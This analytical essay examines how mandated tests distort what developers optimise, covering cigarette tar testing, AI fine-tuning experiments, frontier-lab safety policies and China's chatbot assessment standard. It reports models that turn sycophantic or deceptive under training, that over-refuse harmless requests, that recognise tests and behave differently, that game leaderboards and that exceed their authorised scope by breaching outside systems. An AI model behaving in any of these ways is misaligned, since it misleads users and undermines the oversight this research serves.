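From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, used a smoking machine to compare cigarettes. The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A pad caught the particles in the smoke, and technicians weighed them and subtracted the water and nicotine to get the amount of tar. There was no legal limit on the result, but from the early 1970s manufacturers printed it in their advertisements under an agreement they had reached to avoid an FTC rule, so the arrangement worked much like a reporting requirement.

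Many smokers wanted less tar, so manufacturers competed to lower the measured figure. Sales-weighted average tar per cigarette fell from about 22 milligrams in 1968 to about 12 in the late 1990s. Some of the fall came from using less tobacco, and some from faster-burning paper, which gave the test machine time for fewer puffs. Another important change was filter ventilation, a ring of tiny holes around the filter that lets in air and dilutes the smoke.

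The smoking machine always took the same puff and never covered the ventilation holes in the filter. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke is weak they take larger or more frequent puffs, which researchers call compensation. Their lips and fingers also block some of the holes, often without their noticing.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of each puff is air from the holes. The machine's 35-millilitre puff then contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who takes a 60-millilitre puff and blocks half the holes gets about 45 millilitres of smoke, which is more than the 35 millilitres the machine would draw from a cigarette without holes.

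In the early 1980s, Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay cigarette as having 1 milligram of tar. Grooves along the outside of the filter let in air that diluted the smoke. The grooves stayed open in the testing machine, but smokers' lips could press them shut. Rival manufacturers complained, and the FTC concluded that smokers were getting between 3 and 7 milligrams. The rivals had a commercial reason to expose Barclay, but not to expose the milder form of the same fault in their own ventilated filters.

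Blood tests showed how widespread the fault was. In *Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine* (1983), Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in 272 smokers. Cotinine levels depended on how many cigarettes people smoked but not on the machine's nicotine figure. The tests did not measure tar, but people who smoke harder to get more nicotine also take in more tar.

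The low-tar cigarette is a case of gaming that may have made smoking more dangerous. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that design changes between 1950 and the mid-1980s had brought an important reduction in disease. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, and that ventilated filters may be part of the reason. If so, some of the added risk came from a feature that improved the test score, rather than from neglect.

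### How long each test stayed in use

In each case, someone found the problem by measuring the product in a second way. IIHS crashed the other side of the car, the West Virginia engineers measured emissions on the road, and Benowitz's team tested smokers' blood. The time between finding a problem and changing the test varied widely.

IIHS published its passenger-side results in June 2016 and began rating that side in October 2017. It owned the test and could change it without anyone's permission. Europe kept its old driving cycle for well over a decade while the gap between test results and real-world driving widened, partly because a replacement needed international technical work and then agreement among EU governments, some of which had large car industries to protect.

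The FTC took longest. In 1997, 14 years after Benowitz's study, it proposed having the machine smoke each cigarette a second time, with larger and more frequent puffs. It never adopted the proposal, under which the machine would still have puffed in a fixed way. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept using the official figures to sell "light" cigarettes, and some smokers switched to them instead of quitting. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had known for decades that these cigarettes were no safer. The FTC withdrew its support for the test in November 2008 and did not replace it.

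## Experiments on AI models trained towards one measure

The product tests show what manufacturers built, but not what they would have built without the tests. Researchers can make this kind of comparison more easily with AI models, because they can train a copy of a model towards one goal and compare it with the original.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound friendlier and then checked how often they were wrong. Four were open models of different sizes (two Llamas, a Mistral and a Qwen), and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers took ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations with people, told GPT-4o to rewrite them more warmly without changing the facts, and trained each model to imitate the results.

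The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

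The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. If the law had required only a refusal test like this one, the regulator would have had no sign that the warm models gave worse medical answers.

Retraining can damage a model whatever the new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with blunt, neutral replies. The error rates of these "cold" versions ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

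Developers have a commercial reason to make models more agreeable. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research, reports that matching a user's stated view often gets a model higher ratings. That incentive exists without a mandated test, so a test would cause the extra errors only if it led developers to compete harder on warmth or to move staff away from checking accuracy.

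### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of these declines. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model on the chatbot's original replies, with the tone unchanged, and that version often got worse too. Llama's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65%, the same drop as with warm replies.

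The two groups ran their controls on different models. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of their smallest model, and Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which may lose more from any retraining. GPT-4o may also have improved the replies while changing their tone, which would make the originals worse training material than either rewritten set. So the new control weakens the case against warmth in small models but doesn't settle the question for large ones.

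A second experiment by Shi and colleagues fits their title less well. It used a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the evaluation tasks. Warm training on these examples hardly changed the models' scores on general knowledge, common falsehoods or medical exam questions. But all three models scored lower on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly.

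| Model | Honesty before training | Warm in every reply | Tone chosen to suit the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The models in the last column learned to be firm with mistaken users and warm only when giving emotional support. They were more honest than the uniformly warm models in every case, so using warmth everywhere does seem to have reduced honesty. But the test had only 125 questions, so Qwen's nine-point drop amounts to about 11 of them.

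Training a model to be warm can also weaken its refusals, depending on the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on warm replies and then tried to jailbreak them with prompts designed to get past their safeguards. Ordinary warm training made jailbreaks more successful against two of the four. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the conversations so that the user was blunt and distrustful and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. After training on these conversations, all four models resisted jailbreaks better than the originals and still sounded warmer. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the sign of k depended on how the researchers wrote the training data.

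Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), researchers told 13 models to play characters with different personalities, and nine of them were more sycophantic when the character was more agreeable. But the models were generally less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, a Qwen and a Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They rewarded the models for winning over an audience, without specifying how to do it. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between the versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In one variant, the model also learned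 to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The training worked. With the second method, Llama's new sales pitches beat its old ones in about 56% of simulated comparisons. Human raters preferred the new pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is also 56%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deceptive or harmful content, with these results for the same method:

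| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

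Nine of the ten pairs got worse, but some of the increases are too small to mean much. GPT-4o checked for misleading sales claims three times. For Llama, it found them in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of pitches before training, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% afterwards. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%.

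The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims again increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real audiences might respond differently, because some people would recognise an invented fact and punish the model for it.

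A regulator would also want to know whether a safety test can identify the models most likely to become harmful under this kind of pressure. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, half of whom were easy to please with bad advice. One such user, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. Larger models ended up less harmful than smaller ones when the AI played a life coach, but more harmful when it was a general assistant.

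The researchers compared these outcomes with the models' existing safety scores. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to later harm in any of the three settings, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.21. A sycophancy score predicted harm much better in the general-assistant setting, where models that had scored as less sycophantic later did less harm (correlation −0.87). The sample was small, at eleven models, but the result is a reason not to treat a good jailbreak score as evidence that a model will stay safe once its developer trains it to please users.

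Developers can catch the problem themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They did not train the model directly to earn thumbs-ups, and used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

### Training models to refuse

A mandated weapons test would push developers to train models to refuse, and such training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers added harmful requests paired with safe refusals to the training data of three small models. Two of them then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest resisted more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, as a question about how to "kill" a frozen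 computer program would. Partway through training, the smallest model's refusal rate on ordinary requests reached about 10%.

According to the researchers, training on one request also changes how the model responds to requests it processes similarly. This may cause both over-refusal and useful spillover, such as better refusals of chemical weapons requests after training on biological weapons requests.

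Better training data can ease the tradeoff between resisting attacks and over-refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that adding harmless requests with the same trigger words or patterns as the harmful ones teaches the model not to refuse because of those alone. This greatly reduced over-refusal, while the success rate of attacks on one benchmark still fell from about 85% to 10%. Some tradeoff remained, since using harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones less closely made attacks succeed less often but made the model refuse more.

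Reducing over-refusal can also make a model less safe. *EmoRSS* (2026) tested a method that stops models from refusing harmless requests because the user sounds emotional. Compliance with harmful requests did not increase in one model, but it rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in the other. Before the change, some replies had offered sympathy without answering the question, so a regulator who counted only explicit refusals would underestimate how often users got no help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, measures both over-refusal and harmful compliance because a low rate of one can hide a high rate of the other.

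### How far safety training carries over

Safety gains can extend well beyond the training examples. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), researchers trained models on statements from personality questionnaires, with no examples of harmful requests, and the models became safer. The instructions allowed the models to decline statements that conflicted with their values, which might have taught them to refuse, but the researchers concluded that this instruction did not cause the improvement.

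In other cases, training that improves one measure does little for another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a training method that left one model 62% less sycophantic than ordinary training did, but only 2.1% more likely to refuse harmful requests. For a mandated weapons test to reduce sycophancy too, the effect would have to run in the opposite direction, from refusals to sycophancy. That effect could be stronger, but this result gives little reason to count on it.

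*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone did not make models reliably safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. Inside the models it studied, requests in languages with little training data were only weakly linked to the patterns that safety training had created for English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak links cause the unsafe answers. Whatever the cause, a required test given only in English would leave safety in other languages untested, and developers could not assume that it would improve by itself.

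Even in the tested language, some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes their scores less informative about how they behave in use.

### Experiments without a mandate

These experiments show that some of the tradeoffs in the economic models occur in AI models, at least under particular training methods. They do not show that a legal mandate makes companies choose those methods. Researchers chose the goal in each experiment, and in most they lacked a company's reasons to prevent the side effects they measured. A developer might notice that its warmer model gives worse medical answers and fix it before release, or withdraw it afterwards, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Most of the models were also far smaller than those the new laws cover, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that the effect of size can go either way.

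An experiment on displacement would have to vary the legal requirement. Researchers could recruit pairs of teams, give every team the same model, budget and deadline, and pay each team according to how many users prefer its assistant. In each pair, only one team's model would have to refuse 95% of the questions in a common weapons test. If the models subject to that requirement consistently ended up more sycophantic than the others, the requirement would be the likely cause.

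## What AI developers compete on when they choose their own tests

No experiment has compared developers who face mandated tests with developers who choose their own. The closest thing to a control group is today's AI industry, because most Western laws let developers choose their own tests. If developers already neglect a safety property under these conditions, competition can cause that neglect without a mandated test.

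### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on the most severe risks, listing the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards they will apply. In both policies, some promises depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

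Some of Anthropic's promises are still unconditional. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters on dangerous requests. Its more demanding standards are now recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that some of these were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

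In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

| Developer | What rivals are doing | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
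| Anthropic | All those with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| OpenAI | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To relax its own requirements only under certain conditions |

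"Highly capable" here roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. None of Anthropic's three commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. If it went ahead mainly because rivals' models already posed similar risks, it would have to publish a comparison with those rivals. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report.

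OpenAI's conditions are that it confirms the risk has changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition alone would allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of attacks and the rival's stopped 60% (invented figures), OpenAI could let its rate fall to 70% and still meet it. The third condition is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it is met. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

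The clause may not last much longer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its newest model's hacking abilities, still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

The two policies show that developers expect the safeguards they can maintain to depend partly on their rivals, but not that either company has weakened a safeguard for that reason.

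OpenAI has since argued for common standards on the same grounds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI capabilities may exceed people's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account, because it would gain if its rivals had to slow down.

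The proposal shows that the industry is far from a common measure. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words in a text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If a law limited capabilities based on perplexity alone, developers could presumably keep competing on reasoning.

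### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's answers and reinforcing those that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an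 experiment that separated the causes.

Before release, the update did well on most of the checks OpenAI had chosen. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

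OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' unease, and it relied on the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when other results were good.

OpenAI could then advertise lower sycophancy as an improvement. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer, saying that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It would have had much less basis for that claim without the new evaluation.

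This is the same pattern as in the opening weapons test example, except that here no law required anything. A regulator who saw this pattern a month after a weapons test became compulsory might easily blame the test for it.

The update also shows that public embarrassment can push a developer to fix an untested property within days when the failure is obvious. But a model that became slightly more flattering with each update might attract no complaints. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3, so the problem went well beyond one bad update.

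### Competing for votes on a public ranking

Developers also compete in rankings that outsiders run. In Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, much like a chess rating. No law requires developers to take part, but a high ranking brings publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons. It found that a few large companies could test several private versions of a model before a launch and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

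Choosing the highest-rated of many versions of a model inflates its rating even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the best of 10 equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052.

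The large companies also received more data from the ranking. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a separate test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a broad knowledge test did not improve, so the training seems to have taught it mainly to answer the kind of question Arena users ask.

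LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed parts of the study. It said that its policy on private testing was already public, that any developer could submit models, and that new votes after a launch would correct a lucky rating. New votes do remove the effect of chance over time, but by then the developer has had its publicity. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the ranking.

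Llama 4 also showed that developers will tune a model for conversation to win votes. Meta advertised a second-place LMArena rating for an experimental version tuned this way, but released a different version, which later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

The Arena has no pass mark and mostly measures what users enjoy, so it is weak evidence of how developers would treat a mandated safety test. It does show that a shared public score can lead developers to game it even when the only penalty for a poor result is bad publicity. A legal requirement would make a poor result more damaging, and a developer that could try 27 versions in private would have an advantage on a mandated test too.

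### Which risks the common benchmarks cover

Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies of benchmark flaws published between 2014 and 2024. It concludes that record scores often take priority over broader social concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The researchers deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, so the review can't show what share of benchmarks are badly flawed.

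The review also cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability. A developer can then report progress on safety that it would have made anyway by training a more capable model. If a law made such a benchmark compulsory, developers might need little extra safety work to pass it, so the requirement would take little effort away from other properties of their models and do little good.

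In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice each one tested. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities are central to the loss-of-control risk that the Code requires developers to assess.

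The largest developers do test for these abilities, but they use practical tasks because question sets are a poor way to find out whether an agent can copy itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, has thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research. But outsiders can't easily compare the results, because each company designs its own tasks. A regulator in a hurry to impose a uniform test would find plenty of ready-made questions about factual errors and almost none about loss of control.

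Developers' own choice of tests has a similar bias towards what they can already measure. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk meets five criteria, including that an evaluation can closely track the potential for harm. Capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria go into a research category, with no fixed threshold that blocks release. In April 2025 that category included nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards. Setting thresholds only for things a company can measure is reasonable, but it leaves the least understood risks with the weakest release rules, as a mandated test might.

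### Safety documents written for the law

If laws are already changing what developers test, the change should appear in the documents they publish to comply. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to address California's law and the EU Code. It covers the four risks named in the Code.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune reported criticism of the change because it made testing for political disinformation voluntary. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, in a formal framework, apparently because the EU Code required it. The public descriptions don't show whether OpenAI also did more testing.

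OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework alongside its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that the older framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic similarly keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without using a statutory definition of them, and addresses California's law in separate documents.

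Keeping two sets of documents might limit displacement, because a company's own priorities remain alongside the legal ones, but it might also make displacement harder to see. For example, a company could move most of the staff who work on a risk in its voluntary framework to legally required assessments without changing either document.

Developers' policies already had much in common before these laws took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that recur across companies, such as conditions for halting development and schedules for evaluations. But it describes each policy as unique, with its own approach to risk. The 2026 documents from OpenAI are consistent with policies becoming more alike, with companies naming the same risks but still choosing their own methods and thresholds. Two companies'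 documents are not enough to establish a trend across the industry.

### How staying in scope became a condition of release

An agent stays within its authorised scope if it does only what its task and permissions allow. In 2025 this was a minor part of OpenAI's framework, which set no threshold for exceeding scope in itself. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, was a research category. If a model crossed a threshold for some other danger, such as hacking, OpenAI had to report on its safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions.

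In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached outside systems during testing. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring, introducing safeguards earlier in development and pausing part of its training for two weeks, according to Free Press Journal. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exceeding authorised scope, which had no threshold of its own in 2025, had become a reason not to sell a finished product.

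OpenAI has also changed its written description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully live up to it.

Sycophancy went through the same change in 2025. In both cases, OpenAI already had people studying the problem but made addressing it a condition of release only after a public failure. The commercial incentives differed, however, because many users enjoy flattery, while a business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that goes beyond its instructions. Developers may therefore continue working to keep agents within their instructions even if a mandated test leaves this out, but be quicker to neglect sycophancy.

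OpenAI's work on scope and monitoring may also have taken people and computing power from other safety projects. Free Press Journal reports that the company increased the computing power for studying how its models reason and act, but gives no figures for the resources the company devoted to other risks. A major incident could displace other safety work, as a mandated test could.

### Separating the law's effect from everything else

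None of these developers faced a uniform mandated test, so their behaviour can't show what such a test would change. It also isn't a clean baseline from before regulation, because the EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and companies could prepare for them well before that. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it may have feared another incident, a lawsuit or a stricter law, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

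Like the product tests, these cases are mostly known failures, and much of the evidence comes from the companies. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many updates seemed slightly off to its testers but proved harmless, or how many sycophantic versions it stopped before release.

The new compliance documents allow one comparison that would come closer. Both of OpenAI's frameworks cover some risks, such as biological weapons. Only the framework written for the law makes harmful manipulation a main subject, and neither gives sycophancy its own category. If outside researchers measured all three in every new model, they could see whether manipulation decreased once the law covered it and whether sycophancy got worse at the same time. They would still need to account for the sycophancy tests OpenAI added after GPT-4o and any increase in its total safety spending.

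## China's compulsory tests for generative AI

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must test it against a national list of risks, using common pass marks. This is the closest existing example of a uniform mandated evaluation, although each company writes its own questions. American and European developers still choose most of their own tests.

### Filing a service with the regulator

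The duty to test comes from China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, its provider must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules don't cover AI that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

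Providers can carry out the assessment themselves. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, lists the requirements they check their service against, and they submit a report when they file. Officials can also inspect a service and may ask questions the provider did not prepare for.

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, builds on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also distinguishes China's voluntary technical standards from its binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But the introduction to GB/T 45654 links it to the filing process. A provider that ignored the standard would have to convince the regulator in some other way that its service was safe, so most providers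 have a strong reason to follow it.

CSET (2025), a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy documents, considers it unclear how closely companies will follow such standards while they are rushing to release new models.

### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 lists 31 types of risk (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, English translation). Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, matter mainly for sensitive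 uses such as medical information.

Each provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and tests its model on random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
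| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main text, while the two refusal marks appear only in Appendix B, which describes reference methods for the assessment.

The must-answer bank prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything, which would score 100% on the second test but fail the third. The bank has to include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects where a cautious developer might block too much, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender. A developer therefore can't block every question that mentions an ethnic group, and has to train its model to tell an ordinary question about a minority's customs from a request for content that promotes ethnic hatred.

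This protection has gaps. Twenty questions on one subject make up 4% of a 500-question bank, so a model could refuse them all and usually stay below the 5% limit. The 13 subjects also exclude chemistry and computer security, so a developer could make its model refuse harmless questions about either without failing.

### What a 90% pass mark rewards

The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, not to each type of risk. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 for each of the others. Suppose a model fails every question on nine of the commercial and personal-rights risks, such as privacy and harm to health, but passes all the other questions. If each of the nine has the minimum of 20 questions, the model fails 180 questions in a bank of 2,000. It would score about 91% and usually pass.

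The minimum numbers for all 31 types add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider can choose what the other 870 are about. If it chooses questions that its model always answers acceptably, the model can fail almost 18% of the rest and still reach 90%. Baker's model of imperfect performance measures predicts that providers will be tempted to do this.

The score also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, so an answer that contains a mild stereotype about older workers counts the same as one that reveals somebody's medical records. As with other pass marks, a provider gains little by scoring far above this one, though it may try to do so for fear of being punished for a politically embarrassing answer.

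Developers can easily game these tests. The standard recommends that they keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, train the model on them and then test it again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the rules for building the assessment banks don't require providers to keep the assessment questions out of training. Monthly updates to the banks help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

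DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu helped draft the standard, along with universities, state testing bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies know what is practical to test, but they also had an interest in a test that their own models could pass. Leland warned of the opposite risk, that industries that set their own standards may set them high enough to keep out newcomers. The published text doesn't show whether either motive affected the standard.

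### What the 31 types leave out

None of the 31 types specifically covers helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some broad entries, such as endangering national security or other people's health, could include such a request, but a provider can fill its quota for those entries with other questions. The list also has no entry for sycophancy. Because it concerns the content of a model's answers, it largely misses what an AI agent does. For example, the test would not detect an agent that breaks into a server while writing only harmless status reports.

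Chinese officials know about these risks. The CAC's guidance has included loss of control since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260, the committee behind GB/T 45654, included an appendix on managing the risks of agents in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a policy issued in May 2026 directs developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Compulsory tests may therefore soon cover agent safety.

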